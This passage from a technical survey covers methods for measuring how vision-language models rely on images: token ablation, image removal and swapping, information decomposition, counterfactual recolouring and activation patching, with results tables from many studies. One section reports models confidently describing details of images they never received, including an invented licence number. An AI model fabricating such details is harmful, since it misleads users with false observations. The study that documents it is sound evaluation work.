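| None | 0% | 58.1% | 35.3% |
| Object | 8% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| Random | 8% | 56.6% | 35.1% |
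| Random | 48% | 54.8% | 25.7% |

Replacing almost half of the tokens, chosen at random, with averages lowered the naming score by only 3.3 points, and some of that loss presumably reflects missing evidence. Scattered averages therefore do little general damage on this task, too little to explain the 38.7-point loss from replacing the object's tokens. But the object's tokens form a solid block, and replacing a block may disturb the model differently from replacing scattered tokens. A block of the same shape elsewhere in the image would be a fairer control.

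### Checks for general damage

The most direct check is to ask a question that the missing evidence shouldn't affect. After replacing the dog's tokens, one can ask about the curtains across the room, or ask something that needs no image. If the model now gets these wrong too, the replacement has done general damage. The shuffling experiment passes this check, because LLaVA 1.5 could still name objects it could no longer locate.

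Researchers can also repeat the ablation with several replacements. If zeros break the answer but averages, matched noise and tokens from other images don't, as with the registers, the damage probably comes from the zeros. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which tests visual tokens that a model generates during its reasoning, also recommends inserting the correct tokens where researchers know them. If these don't improve the answer, the model may be unable to use good information at those positions, which would explain a small effect from zeros or noise.

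Norms and similarities can show that an activation is unusual, but they need a sensible baseline. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, measures how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones with the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. By default it flags values of D above 2. For normally distributed activations with *k* dimensions, however, the average of D² is *k*, so an ordinary vector with 4,096 dimensions has a D of about 64. Comparing the replacement with ordinary activations that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ avoids this problem. The library also labels a flagged activation harmful if its effect on the output is large, although deleting important evidence has a large effect too.

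Even a well-calibrated distance measure can fail to detect misleading patches. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four text-only models hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. They then tested whether distance from ordinary activations could identify the patches that produced the expected answer through these pathways. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, and no higher than 0.62 on any task.

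Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They kept the later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much support for the answer disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. A version for visual tokens could keep the later neurons within their ordinary range after an ablation and check whether the right answer returns. If it does, the evidence was still there and the strange input had obscured it. But the test may miss the problem if every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is new. In that case, its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

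## Measuring total reliance by removing or swapping the whole image

Overwriting the dog's visual tokens requires knowing where they are, and evidence in other tokens or routes may still preserve the answer. Replacing the whole photograph with an image that doesn't show a dog avoids both problems. The tokens around the dog, the register tokens, the question tokens and any backup heads all get their information about the dog from the pixels, so none of them can restore it once the pixels change. Redundancy and self-repair therefore can't hide the effect of changing the whole image.

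If p(y | v, q) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *q* about image *v*, the test compares

p(y | v, q) with p(y | v′, q)

where v′ is the replacement, or no image at all. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it is often the only test possible on closed models. Companies offer these through an interface that accepts images and text and returns text. Outsiders can't overwrite a visual token in such a model, but they can send it a different picture.

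The image must be the only thing that changes and the only source of the evidence in question. The model could still get the answer from a file name or caption that mentions the dog.

### What each replacement measures

| Replacement | What the comparison measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| No image | How much the picture adds to the text | The model may refuse, or answer as if it had an image |
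| Blank image | How much the picture's content adds when the model still receives an image | A blank picture is evidence that the object is absent |
| Noise image | The same, with varied pixels instead of uniform ones | Unusual visual tokens may disturb the model |
| Another question's image | Whether the answer depends on the picture matching the question | The new picture supplies evidence of its own |

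A model that reads images well should answer "no" to "Is there a dog in this image?" when the image is blank. Blanking the images therefore lowers its accuracy from 100% to 0% if every photograph in the test shows a dog, but only to 50% if half of them do. With no image at all, the same model might guess "yes" every time and still score 100% on the first test.

A mismatched photograph can also happen to have the same right answer as the original. If half of the photographs show a dog, a random substitute has the same answer to "Is there a dog?" half the time. A researcher can avoid this by choosing substitutes with a different answer, or by editing the original picture so that the answer changes, which the next section covers.

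### Accuracy, changed answers and changed probabilities

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, a(image) − a(blind), where the blind run has no image or an uninformative one. Its size is hard to interpret without the chance level *c*, the accuracy that random guessing would give. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore calculate how much of the above-chance accuracy remains:

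retention = (a(blind) − c) / (a(image) − c)

They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has maths problems with diagrams.

| | With image | Without image | Chance | Accuracy drop | Uncorrected ratio | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 8.4 points | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 7.1 points | 0.85 | 0.66 |

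The two benchmarks have similar accuracy drops and uncorrected ratios. After the correction, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and two thirds on MathVerse. The 95% intervals, 0.09 to 0.45 and 0.57 to 0.74, don't overlap. The correction still treats every option as equally likely, so a model that picks the option that is most often right can score above chance without using the question.

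Accuracy can also stay level while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without their images, with these invented results:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 45 | 15 |
| **Wrong with image** | 15 | 25 |

Accuracy is 60% in both runs, so the drop is zero, even though the image corrected 15 answers and spoiled 15 others. The answer-flip rate, the share of questions whose top answer changes, is at least 30%. It could be as high as 55% if there are more than two options, because the 25 answers that were wrong in both runs may have changed from one wrong option to another. Models that sample their answers randomly also change some answers when the image stays the same, so the flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs with the original image.

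The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions captures changes in confidence, which the other two measures miss. If the image raises the probability of "dog" from 60% to 99%, and "cat" is the only alternative, the divergence is about 0.14 out of a possible 0.69. Divergence is the most sensitive of the three measures, but it doesn't show whether the answer improved. When a closed model doesn't report probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

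### Results that depend on the replacement

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *EngIntervene*, compared removing the image with swapping it for a mismatched one, using questions about engineering drawings, diagrams and photographs of equipment. The mismatched images came from other questions of the same type in the same field of engineering. The table shows average scores for five openly available models. Recognition scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the other scores come from rubrics that credit each required point and penalise serious errors.

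| Task | Correct image | No image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising parts and their functions | 57.6 | 37.7 | 34.0 |
| Explaining how parts work together | 37.8 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Diagnosing faults | 39.4 | 32.0 | 18.0 |
| Judging or proposing a design change | 50.4 | 47.1 | 32.0 |

Removing the image lowers explanation scores by 11 points, and swapping it for another lowers them by 27. After a swap, the models described components and connections from the wrong drawing and lost points under the rubric. The 27-point drop therefore includes both the effect of losing the right evidence and the effect of seeing false evidence. For recognition, where a wrong choice scores zero with no further penalty, removing and swapping the image give similar scores.

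How much the correct image helps doesn't predict the size of the extra damage. Compared with no image, the correct image raised Gemma 4-31B's average score across the four tasks by 9.5 points, while a mismatched image lowered it by 20.0. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was 13.3 points and the loss was 6.9. A researcher who used only mismatched images would conclude that Gemma relies on pictures more than Qwen does, but would conclude the opposite from the text-only run alone.

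Gemma's scores on design changes differ most between the two tests. The model scored 51.3 with the correct image, 51.3 without an image and 26.9 with a mismatched one. Removing the image suggests no reliance, but the swap shows that the model was sensitive to the picture's content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text of these questions, which states the goal, the proposed change and the conditions to preserve, often gives enough information for a partly correct answer. The correct image may then repeat what is in the text. It is also possible that the model makes little use of a picture that fits the text but is distracted by one that doesn't.

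The ranking of replacements can also change with what researchers measure. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in PaliGemma 2 that respond to spatial relations, unsafe content or written text. They kept the prompt fixed, replaced the image and measured how much each feature's average activation fell, using 300 samples per feature.

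| Features for | Another image | Blank image | Noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Written text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

Batra and colleagues write that the blank image was the most disruptive throughout, but the noise image lowered activation more for spatial features. Swapping in another image lowered activation least in every group of features, whereas it did the most harm in the engineering study. The difference makes sense because the substitutes came from the same set of images. A photograph containing a sign with different words can still activate a feature for written text, but an answer about the words on the sign would change. Most of the activation remained after every replacement, so the prompt probably contributes to it. A 37% fall in activation doesn't mean that 37% of the answer relies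 on the image.

The choice of metric can hide a difference between ways of replacing the image. In *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict how difficult students find a maths question. The model received an image of the question and a typed copy of its text. On 145 new questions, they kept the text and replaced the image.

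| Image | Typical error (RMSE) | Rank correlation with true difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.497 | 0.785 |
| Blank | 0.945 | 0.679 |
| Another question's | 0.964 | 0.112 |

The two replacements give almost the same error, and both errors are higher than the 0.820 from always predicting the average difficulty. But with a blank image, the model still ranked the questions fairly well because the typed text indicated which ones were harder. Its predictions were on the wrong scale. With another question's image, even the ranking was nearly random.

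Chen and colleagues warn that these results don't measure reliance on diagrams. Each image shows the whole question, including the wording and answer options, and 69 of the 145 questions have no diagram or other visual component. Replacing the image therefore also removes or contradicts printed text. The same caution applies to screenshots, scanned documents and charts with labels. Blanking only the diagram, or only the words, would show which the model needs.

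### Answers about images that aren't there

Leaving out the image avoids the evidence a replacement could add, but it is an imperfect baseline because models often answer as if they had received an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what number a licence plate shows, and sent them to models without any picture. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without mentioning the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave a specific Texas licence number. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

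They also ran four models on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, with and without the visual input, using the same prompts in both runs. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the visual input. This ratio isn't corrected for chance, and correcting it makes a considerable difference. The correction is possible for three of the benchmarks, because Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without images. The last column assumes four equally likely options for MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions, and five for the two biomedical benchmarks.

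| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 with images | Without images | Uncorrected ratio | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 still kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without images, which means much of the accuracy these benchmarks measure doesn't require the image. The paper's own counts conflict with its further claim that every model on every benchmark scored more without images than the images added. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

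The baseline also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.1, this time telling the model that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1 did better without this instruction in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

Suppose a model scores 76% with images, 48% with no image and the same prompt, and 40% with no image and a prompt telling it to guess. The accuracy drop is 28 points with the unchanged prompt and 36 with the guessing prompt. The unchanged prompt is better for measuring total reliance because only the image differs between the two runs. To find out how well a model can answer from the text alone, researchers should try several prompts and use the highest score.

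Asadi and colleagues propose that a model in its usual mode exploits hidden patterns in a benchmark and becomes more conservative when told to guess. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the instruction to guess also asked the model to use its knowledge and give a reason. But benchmarks do contain such patterns. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed, and on new questions from the same benchmark it scored higher than the larger VLMs and more than 10% higher than radiologists. This shows how well a model can do on the benchmark from the text alone, but not that a VLM uses the same clues when it has the X-ray.

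Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without an image, to keep only questions that need one. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the three benchmarks, partly because models can guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and with four options on 58%. So a deleted question may still require the image. Some of the remaining questions have text that suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1, even with images, scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing.

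### Grey canvases in testing and training

Whether a model relies on an image when it answers is a separate question from whether it learned its skill from images. Ye and colleagues tested both by using uniform grey pictures at different stages. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. One version saw the real diagrams during training and another saw only grey canvases. Their reported gains give these accuracies:

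| Training | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Grey canvases | 30.0% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

Both trained versions lost most of their accuracy without the real diagrams, so they relied on the diagrams at test time. Yet training on grey canvases produced a gain of 12.5 points, compared with 23.8 for training on real diagrams. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey canvases produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. Ye and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen ways of answering that don't depend on a picture, which the model can then combine with information from the test image.

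They then built a task that is impossible without the picture. The model sees a plot of labelled points and has to give, for example, the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The question doesn't name the point, and the answer is a number rather than a choice between options. On plots with 20 points, training on real plots raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy was zero with grey canvases at test time, which is easier to interpret than a fall to an uncertain guessing level. Training on grey canvases barely improved accuracy on real plots.

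In another version, they kept the real pictures in training but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned nearly full reward, but its score when answering from the picture alone rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after the same amount of training without captions. Text that supplies the same evidence as the image can evidently make a model learn to use the image less. Such text can also hide reliance on the image when researchers test the finished model.

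### Evidence that the image and the text both supply

Suppose the prompt with the dog photograph includes the caption "My dog on the bed", and the model can identify the animal from either source. Removing the photograph leaves the caption, so the answer doesn't change. This is another OR gate, but one of the two carriers is now outside the image. Changing every pixel handles redundancy only among visual carriers, not between the image and the text.

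Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, makes this exact. Let V be the image, L the text and Y the answer. The mutual information I(V; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. The method splits the information that image and text together give about the answer into four parts. R is redundant information, which the image and the text each supply on their own. U(V) and U(L) are the information unique to the image and to the text, respectively. S is synergy, the information that only the two together supply.

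I(V; Y) = R + U(V)

I(L; Y) = R + U(L)

I(V, L; Y) = R + U(V) + U(L) + S

Removing the image while keeping the text corresponds to what the image adds once the text is known. Subtracting the second line from the third gives

I(V; Y | L) = U(V) + S

R no longer appears. The three equations don't determine the four parts, so the method needs one more definition. A common choice is to define U(V) as the smallest value of I(V; Y | L) over all joint distributions Q that preserve how the image and the text each relate to the answer but let the relation between image and text vary. The other parts then follow from the equations.

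In the example below, half of the photographs show a dog and half show a cat, and the model always answers correctly, so its answer carries one bit of information.

| Text | R | U(V) | S | I(V; Y) | I(V; Y given L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which animal is this?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same question with a correct caption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Is this a dog?" or "Is this a cat?", equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

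In the bottom row, neither the photograph nor the question alone determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and removing the image reveals this kind of reliance in full. In the middle row, the image alone is enough to give the answer, but removing it reveals no reliance. This row is a counterexample to Asadi and colleagues' claim that systems whose outputs don't shift without the visual input are by definition not grounding their reasoning in it. A model could use both sources there and still give the same output when either is missing.

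A mismatched image can reveal some of what removal misses. If a photograph of a cat appears with the caption about a dog and the model's answer switches to "cat", the picture affects the answer. This may be what happened with Gemma on design changes. If the answer stays "dog", the picture may still have contributed, since the caption could have outweighed it.

Removing the image can still reveal a model's reliance on it when the text carries the same information, because the model may be unable to use the text alone. In the study of maths questions, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the image alone had an error of 0.521, and one trained on both image and text had an error of 0.523. A text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, also had an error of 0.521. The text was therefore about as useful as the image, but adding it to the image made almost no difference. Yet when Chen and colleagues blanked the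 image for the version trained on both, its error doubled to 1.075 because it had learned to make predictions with the image present and couldn't adjust to its absence.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, estimated the four parts for 26 VLMs on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Here Y is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. They found that R and U(V) were consistently small. Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE. On a medical benchmark and a test of hallucinated relations, synergy was lower and information unique to the text was higher. If these estimates are right, then on such benchmarks removing the image misses little of the model's reliance on it. This seems plausible, since a question written to test vision rarely states what the picture shows.

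However, the method probably underestimates R. To measure what the image supplies alone, Xiu and colleagues replaced all the text vectors with random noise, including those for the question and the answer options. Given a picture of a dog but no question, a model has little basis for scoring option A above option B. When the model gave all the options low scores, the researchers also replaced its answer with equal probabilities. Both choices tend to reduce I(V; Y), which R can't exceed, so information that the image and the text share may be counted as synergy or as unique to the text.

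To measure the overlap between text and image, a test could keep the question and the options and remove only the text that describes the picture, first alone and then together with the image. A positive interaction between the image and that text would suggest that they share evidence the model can use. The test works only if the descriptive text can be separated from the question, as a caption can. In many of the engineering questions it can't, because the sentence that sets the task also describes the design.

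## Counterfactual images and transplanted image states

Suppose we show a vision-language model a photograph of a yellow banana and ask, "What color is this banana?" Removing the photograph may not change the answer, because the model can rely on what it learned in training, that bananas are yellow. A counterfactual image shows a blue banana instead, which conflicts with what the model learned. If the model now answers "blue", the color in the picture determined the answer.

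In this invented example, memory adds 4 to the lead of "yellow" over "blue", and the picture adds 6 to the lead of whichever colour it shows. The probabilities assume these are the only two possible answers.

| Picture | Lead of "yellow" | Probability of "yellow" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 10 | 99.995% | yellow |
| None | 4 | 98.2% | yellow |
| Blue banana | −2 | 11.9% | blue |

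Removing the picture lowers the lead by 6 but leaves the answer the same, while recolouring the banana lowers it by 12 and changes the answer. An unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the picture. If the picture contributed only 3, the lead would be 7 with the original picture, 4 with no picture and 1 with the recoloured banana, and the model would answer "yellow" every time.

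### How Visual CounterFact changes colours and sizes

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a set of such pictures called Visual CounterFact, which includes the blue strawberries from the experiments on attention heads. They began with objects that have a typical colour. Some came from a survey in which 100 people listed the attributes of objects, and they kept an object if at least 30% named the same colour. For others, GPT-4o supplied the typical colour. They retrieved three photographs of each object on a white background, and GPT-4o scored them on realism and on whether the object, colour and background were right. They kept the best photograph of each object, which left 575 objects.

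To choose a new colour, they asked LLaVA-Next for the object's colour and picked one of its five least likely answers among common colours. They avoided changes that are hard to see, such as red to orange. They outlined the object with a segmentation tool and changed only the hue inside the outline, so texture and shading stayed the same. For a second task, they pasted two objects side by side and reversed their usual relative sizes, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry. This gave 877 further pairs.

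They asked two kinds of question about each colour picture: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" They also asked corresponding questions about size. The edit changes the right answer to the first kind but not to the second. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and task | "This", original | "This", edited | "Most", original | "Most", edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
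| LLaVA-Next, colour | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 89.9% | 82.2% | 89.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.2% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 23.2% |

On "this" questions, a small drop in accuracy indicates strong reliance on the image, the opposite of what it indicates when researchers remove the image. LLaVA-Next's accuracy on colour fell by only 0.4 points, but it was right about both pictures in at least 64% of pairs, so at least that share of its answers must have changed. Counting changed answers avoids the confusion. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a newer benchmark of counterfactual images, also sorts answers about edited pictures into those that are correct, those that follow the model's prior knowledge, and others.

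The "most" questions show how editing an image can reveal reliance that removing it would probably miss. A model can answer them from memory, so removing a picture of a red strawberry should change little. Yet recolouring the strawberry lowered accuracy by 40 to 46 points. The picture affected an answer that didn't require it, perhaps because the models interpreted the question as being about the pictured strawberry.

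### What an edit measures

Recolouring a strawberry measures only how much the model relies on the strawberry's colour. The shape, texture and background are the same in both pictures, and the question names the object, so the comparison can't show whether the model used the shape. A model could answer correctly after every change of colour and still miss every change of position. To estimate total reliance from edits, researchers would have to change everything in the image that could matter, which amounts to replacing the image.

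Wang and colleagues edit objects, attributes and relations in natural photographs, which covers more kinds of evidence. But they keep only questions that the edit made the model get wrong, so their data can't show how often the model relies on such evidence in general.

When an edit doesn't change the answer, the evidence may still have reached the language model. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the pictured colour from a model's internal states. The classifiers' confidence in that colour was about the same whether the model's final scores favoured the pictured colour or the remembered one. A model that answers "yellow" for a blue banana may therefore have encoded the blue but given more weight to the remembered colour.

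### Patching a yellow banana into a blue one

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used the recoloured pictures for activation patching, to find which positions carry the colour. They tested 100 colour pairs in each of nine models. At a single layer, they inserted states from the run on the original picture into the run on the recoloured one. They then counted flips, meaning answers that changed from the pictured colour ("blue") to the remembered one ("yellow").

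They chose which layer to patch with the logit lens, which decodes a state into words. They applied it to the last position to find the crossover, the first layer at which "blue" reliably overtakes "yellow". In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the average crossover was at about layer 20 of 28, and they patched at layer 18. The table gives the crossover as a share of the model's depth and the number of flips out of 100.

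| Model | Crossover depth | All positions | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 |

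Patching only the last position flipped 0% to 1% of answers.

Patching all positions flipped 60% to 84%, but this isn't evidence that the chosen layer is special. Later layers compute only from the states they receive, so once all of those come from the yellow banana, the model has to begin its answer as it did for the yellow banana, whichever layer the researcher patched. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that redundancy across layers partly explains the missing flips, but no redundant copy of "blue" could affect the first word after such a patch. Instead, some models had already answered "yellow" for the recoloured picture, and others switched to a third word. In the smaller Qwen2-VL, the 82 flips are 93% of the cases in which it had originally given the pictured colour.

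No answer changed from "yellow" to "blue" in the 900 tests, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret as a one-way causal effect. But the inserted states always came from a picture of the usual colour, so nothing in them favoured "blue". Inserting blue-banana states into the yellow-banana run would test the other direction.

### Flips that need both groups of tokens

In the smaller Qwen2-VL, patching the image tokens flipped 57 answers, patching the text tokens flipped none, and patching both flipped 82. The interaction is

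I(image, text) = 82 − 57 − 0 = 25

At least 25 answers changed to "yellow" only when both groups were patched. Leaving either group unpatched was enough to prevent the change, as expected if both groups held the colour by layer 18. A researcher who patched only the text tokens would have concluded that they carried no evidence.

Counts of changed answers can also produce such an interaction when two contributions add, but that explanation is less plausible here. Suppose "blue" leads "yellow" by 5 logits in the run on the blue banana, and "yellow" leads by 7 in the run on the yellow one. Patching everything then moves the lead by 12. If the effects of the two groups add, one of them must be at least 6, which is enough to reverse a lead of 5. A flip that needs both groups therefore implies either that their effects don't add or that "yellow" had the smaller lead. A smaller lead for "yellow"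 seems unlikely to be common, since memory and picture both support "yellow" in the original run. A single patch might also have produced a third colour, which the count would miss. Reporting the logits would show which of these happened.

Noising gives this pattern when evidence is shared. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they restored components in runs with noisy images.

In the three largest models, patching the image tokens alone recovered the full effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this to scale, but depth could also explain it. The two models with a clear shortfall, Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B, have the latest crossovers, so their text positions had more layers to take up the colour before the patch. The larger versions of both have earlier crossovers. Patching all nine models at several matching depths would separate the effects of size and depth.

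### Why patching the last position failed

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching doesn't work for VLMs because visual information is spread over many image tokens. Their text-token test suggests a simpler reason. It replaced the states of the text tokens with those from the yellow banana, and almost no answer changed to "yellow". If the text tokens include the last position, as the division into two groups implies, the evidence for "blue" must have come from the image tokens, through attention in later layers. Patching the last position at the same depth as the test would then fail even if a single image token held the colour.

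The choice of layer makes this likely. In LLaVA 1.5, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at layer 12 of 32, while Neo and colleagues found that blocking attention from the last position to the object's tokens did the most damage in layers 15 to 24. The transplanted state was therefore inserted before the model had finished drawing information from the image.

In a LLaVA-type model, the effect of a patch is fixed at both ends of the network. The table shows the effect on the first word of the answer when the two runs have the same prompt and the same number of image tokens.

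| Patched positions | Before the first layer | In the middle | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full | Full | Full |
| All image tokens | Full | Falls with depth | None |
| Text before the last position | None | Can rise and fall | None |
| Last position | None | Rises with depth | Full |

Before the first layer, the last position holds the same vector in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. After the last layer, the model computes its next word from that position alone, so swapping it replaces the answer with the other run's. In every model, the effect must appear somewhere between these two points, so a test at one middle layer can't show that the method fails.

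*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) locates the switch for questions about where objects are, using last-position swaps at different layers in five models, including the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from the banana tests. Swaps in late layers made every model give the counterfactual answer. In Qwen2-VL, the transition came at layers 18 to 21 of 28. Swaps between the early and late phases made the models give the answer found at the counterfactual's place in the order of objects. The transplanted state apparently encoded a place in that order, which later layers used to look up an answer from the unpatched positions.

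Golovanevsky and colleagues also changed answers by intervening only at the last position. They averaged the difference between that position's states for "this" and "most" questions about the same edited pictures, then added the average back at that position over several layers. In layers 16 to 19 of LLaVA-Next, this changed 90% of the colour answers they tested from the remembered colour to the pictured one. It also raised attention to the image tokens by up to 40%, compared with 13% when they changed the wording of the question. The intervention may have worked by making later layers draw more on the picture, rather than by supplying the colour itself. Lietzow and colleagues likewise swapped last-position states between two questions about one picture, so their swaps test whether the model follows memory or the picture, not where the new colour enters.

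### From an edited region to a safety verdict

In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes whether a request is safe. In one pair, the prompt is "Can I cross the light now?" and the traffic signal differs. The models had to answer "Yes" for safe or "No" for unsafe. The researchers patched both the edited part of the image and the last position at every layer.

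Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used only pairs that the model classified correctly. They inserted states from the safe run into the unsafe run and based the restoration score on the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers. The table shows the first layer, counting from 0, at which patching the last position gave a mean score above 0.5.

| Model | Pairs used | Total layers | First layer above 0.5 | Score there | Score one layer earlier |
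|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25 | 64 | 44 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15 | 28 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 48 | 26 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

A researcher who patched InternVL3 only at layer 17 would have found that the last position hardly mattered, but the same patch at layer 18 transferred half of the difference. The exact scores are uncertain because the samples are small and because pairs could be included even when their two probabilities barely differed, which makes the score unstable.

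Patching the visual tokens of the edited region had a substantial effect in early layers, but this effect fell to about zero before patching the last position became strongly effective. In the layers between, neither patch did much, although the answer still depended on the image. Patching the most relevant word of the prompt also had a small effect on average. The evidence may have been in other text positions, or spread over several positions so that no single patch could transfer it.

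Patching the region generally gave a score below 1, even in the early layers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested pairs with the same picture but one changed word in the prompt. Patching that word's token in the first layers recovered nearly the whole difference. A changed word enters the language model at one position, whereas the encoder can spread a changed traffic light over many visual tokens.

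Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this kind of spread in an image classifier they trained to count shapes. They removed one shape from a picture of two. Then they patched the token of the remaining shape, which looks the same in both pictures, from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the classifier's count from 1 to 2. The unedited shape's token carried information about the edit, so patching only the edited region would have missed that information.

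### Sweeping layers and positions together

Given these results, patching should cover a grid with a column for each layer and a row for each group of positions. The groups should include the edited region, the remaining image tokens, the question, the role markers and the last position. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes one row of such a grid, swapping the whole sequence of visual tokens between two images at a chosen layer while leaving the text tokens unchanged. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, Wang and colleagues found that restoring image tokens mattered in the early layers and restoring question tokens mattered more after about layer 15. Salazar and colleagues compared recognition with spatial relations and found that the rows can also differ between tasks.

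Testing combined groups at each layer would reveal the 25 joint flips in Qwen2-VL, which would appear in neither the image row nor the text row if each group were tested alone. One useful combination is the edited region together with the rest of the image. If this combination raises the early score from below 1 to about 1, the missing evidence was in the other visual tokens.

Patching a range of layers doesn't always tell us more than patching only the last layer in the range. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes swapping the last position's state at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and over four ranges of layers. Earlier positions can't attend to the last one, so the final replacement in a range overwrites the effect of the earlier replacements. For the next word, patching the last position throughout layers 12 to 18 is therefore the same as patching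 it at layer 18. But text positions attend to image tokens at every layer, so patching those tokens from layer 12 prevents the text from reading the originals in layers 13 to 18. A patch at layer 18 alone can't remove what the text has already read from them.

The logit lens isn't a reliable way to choose a layer to patch in advance, because a state can encode the answer before later layers overwrite it. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues could read Qwen2.5-VL's answer from the last position with high accuracy from layer 40, but patching that position didn't transfer half of the difference until layer 44. In Gemma, the gap was six layers. Huang and Chang found a similar delay in their counting model, where the class token held the count by the middle layers but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

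### Edit artefacts and unnatural images

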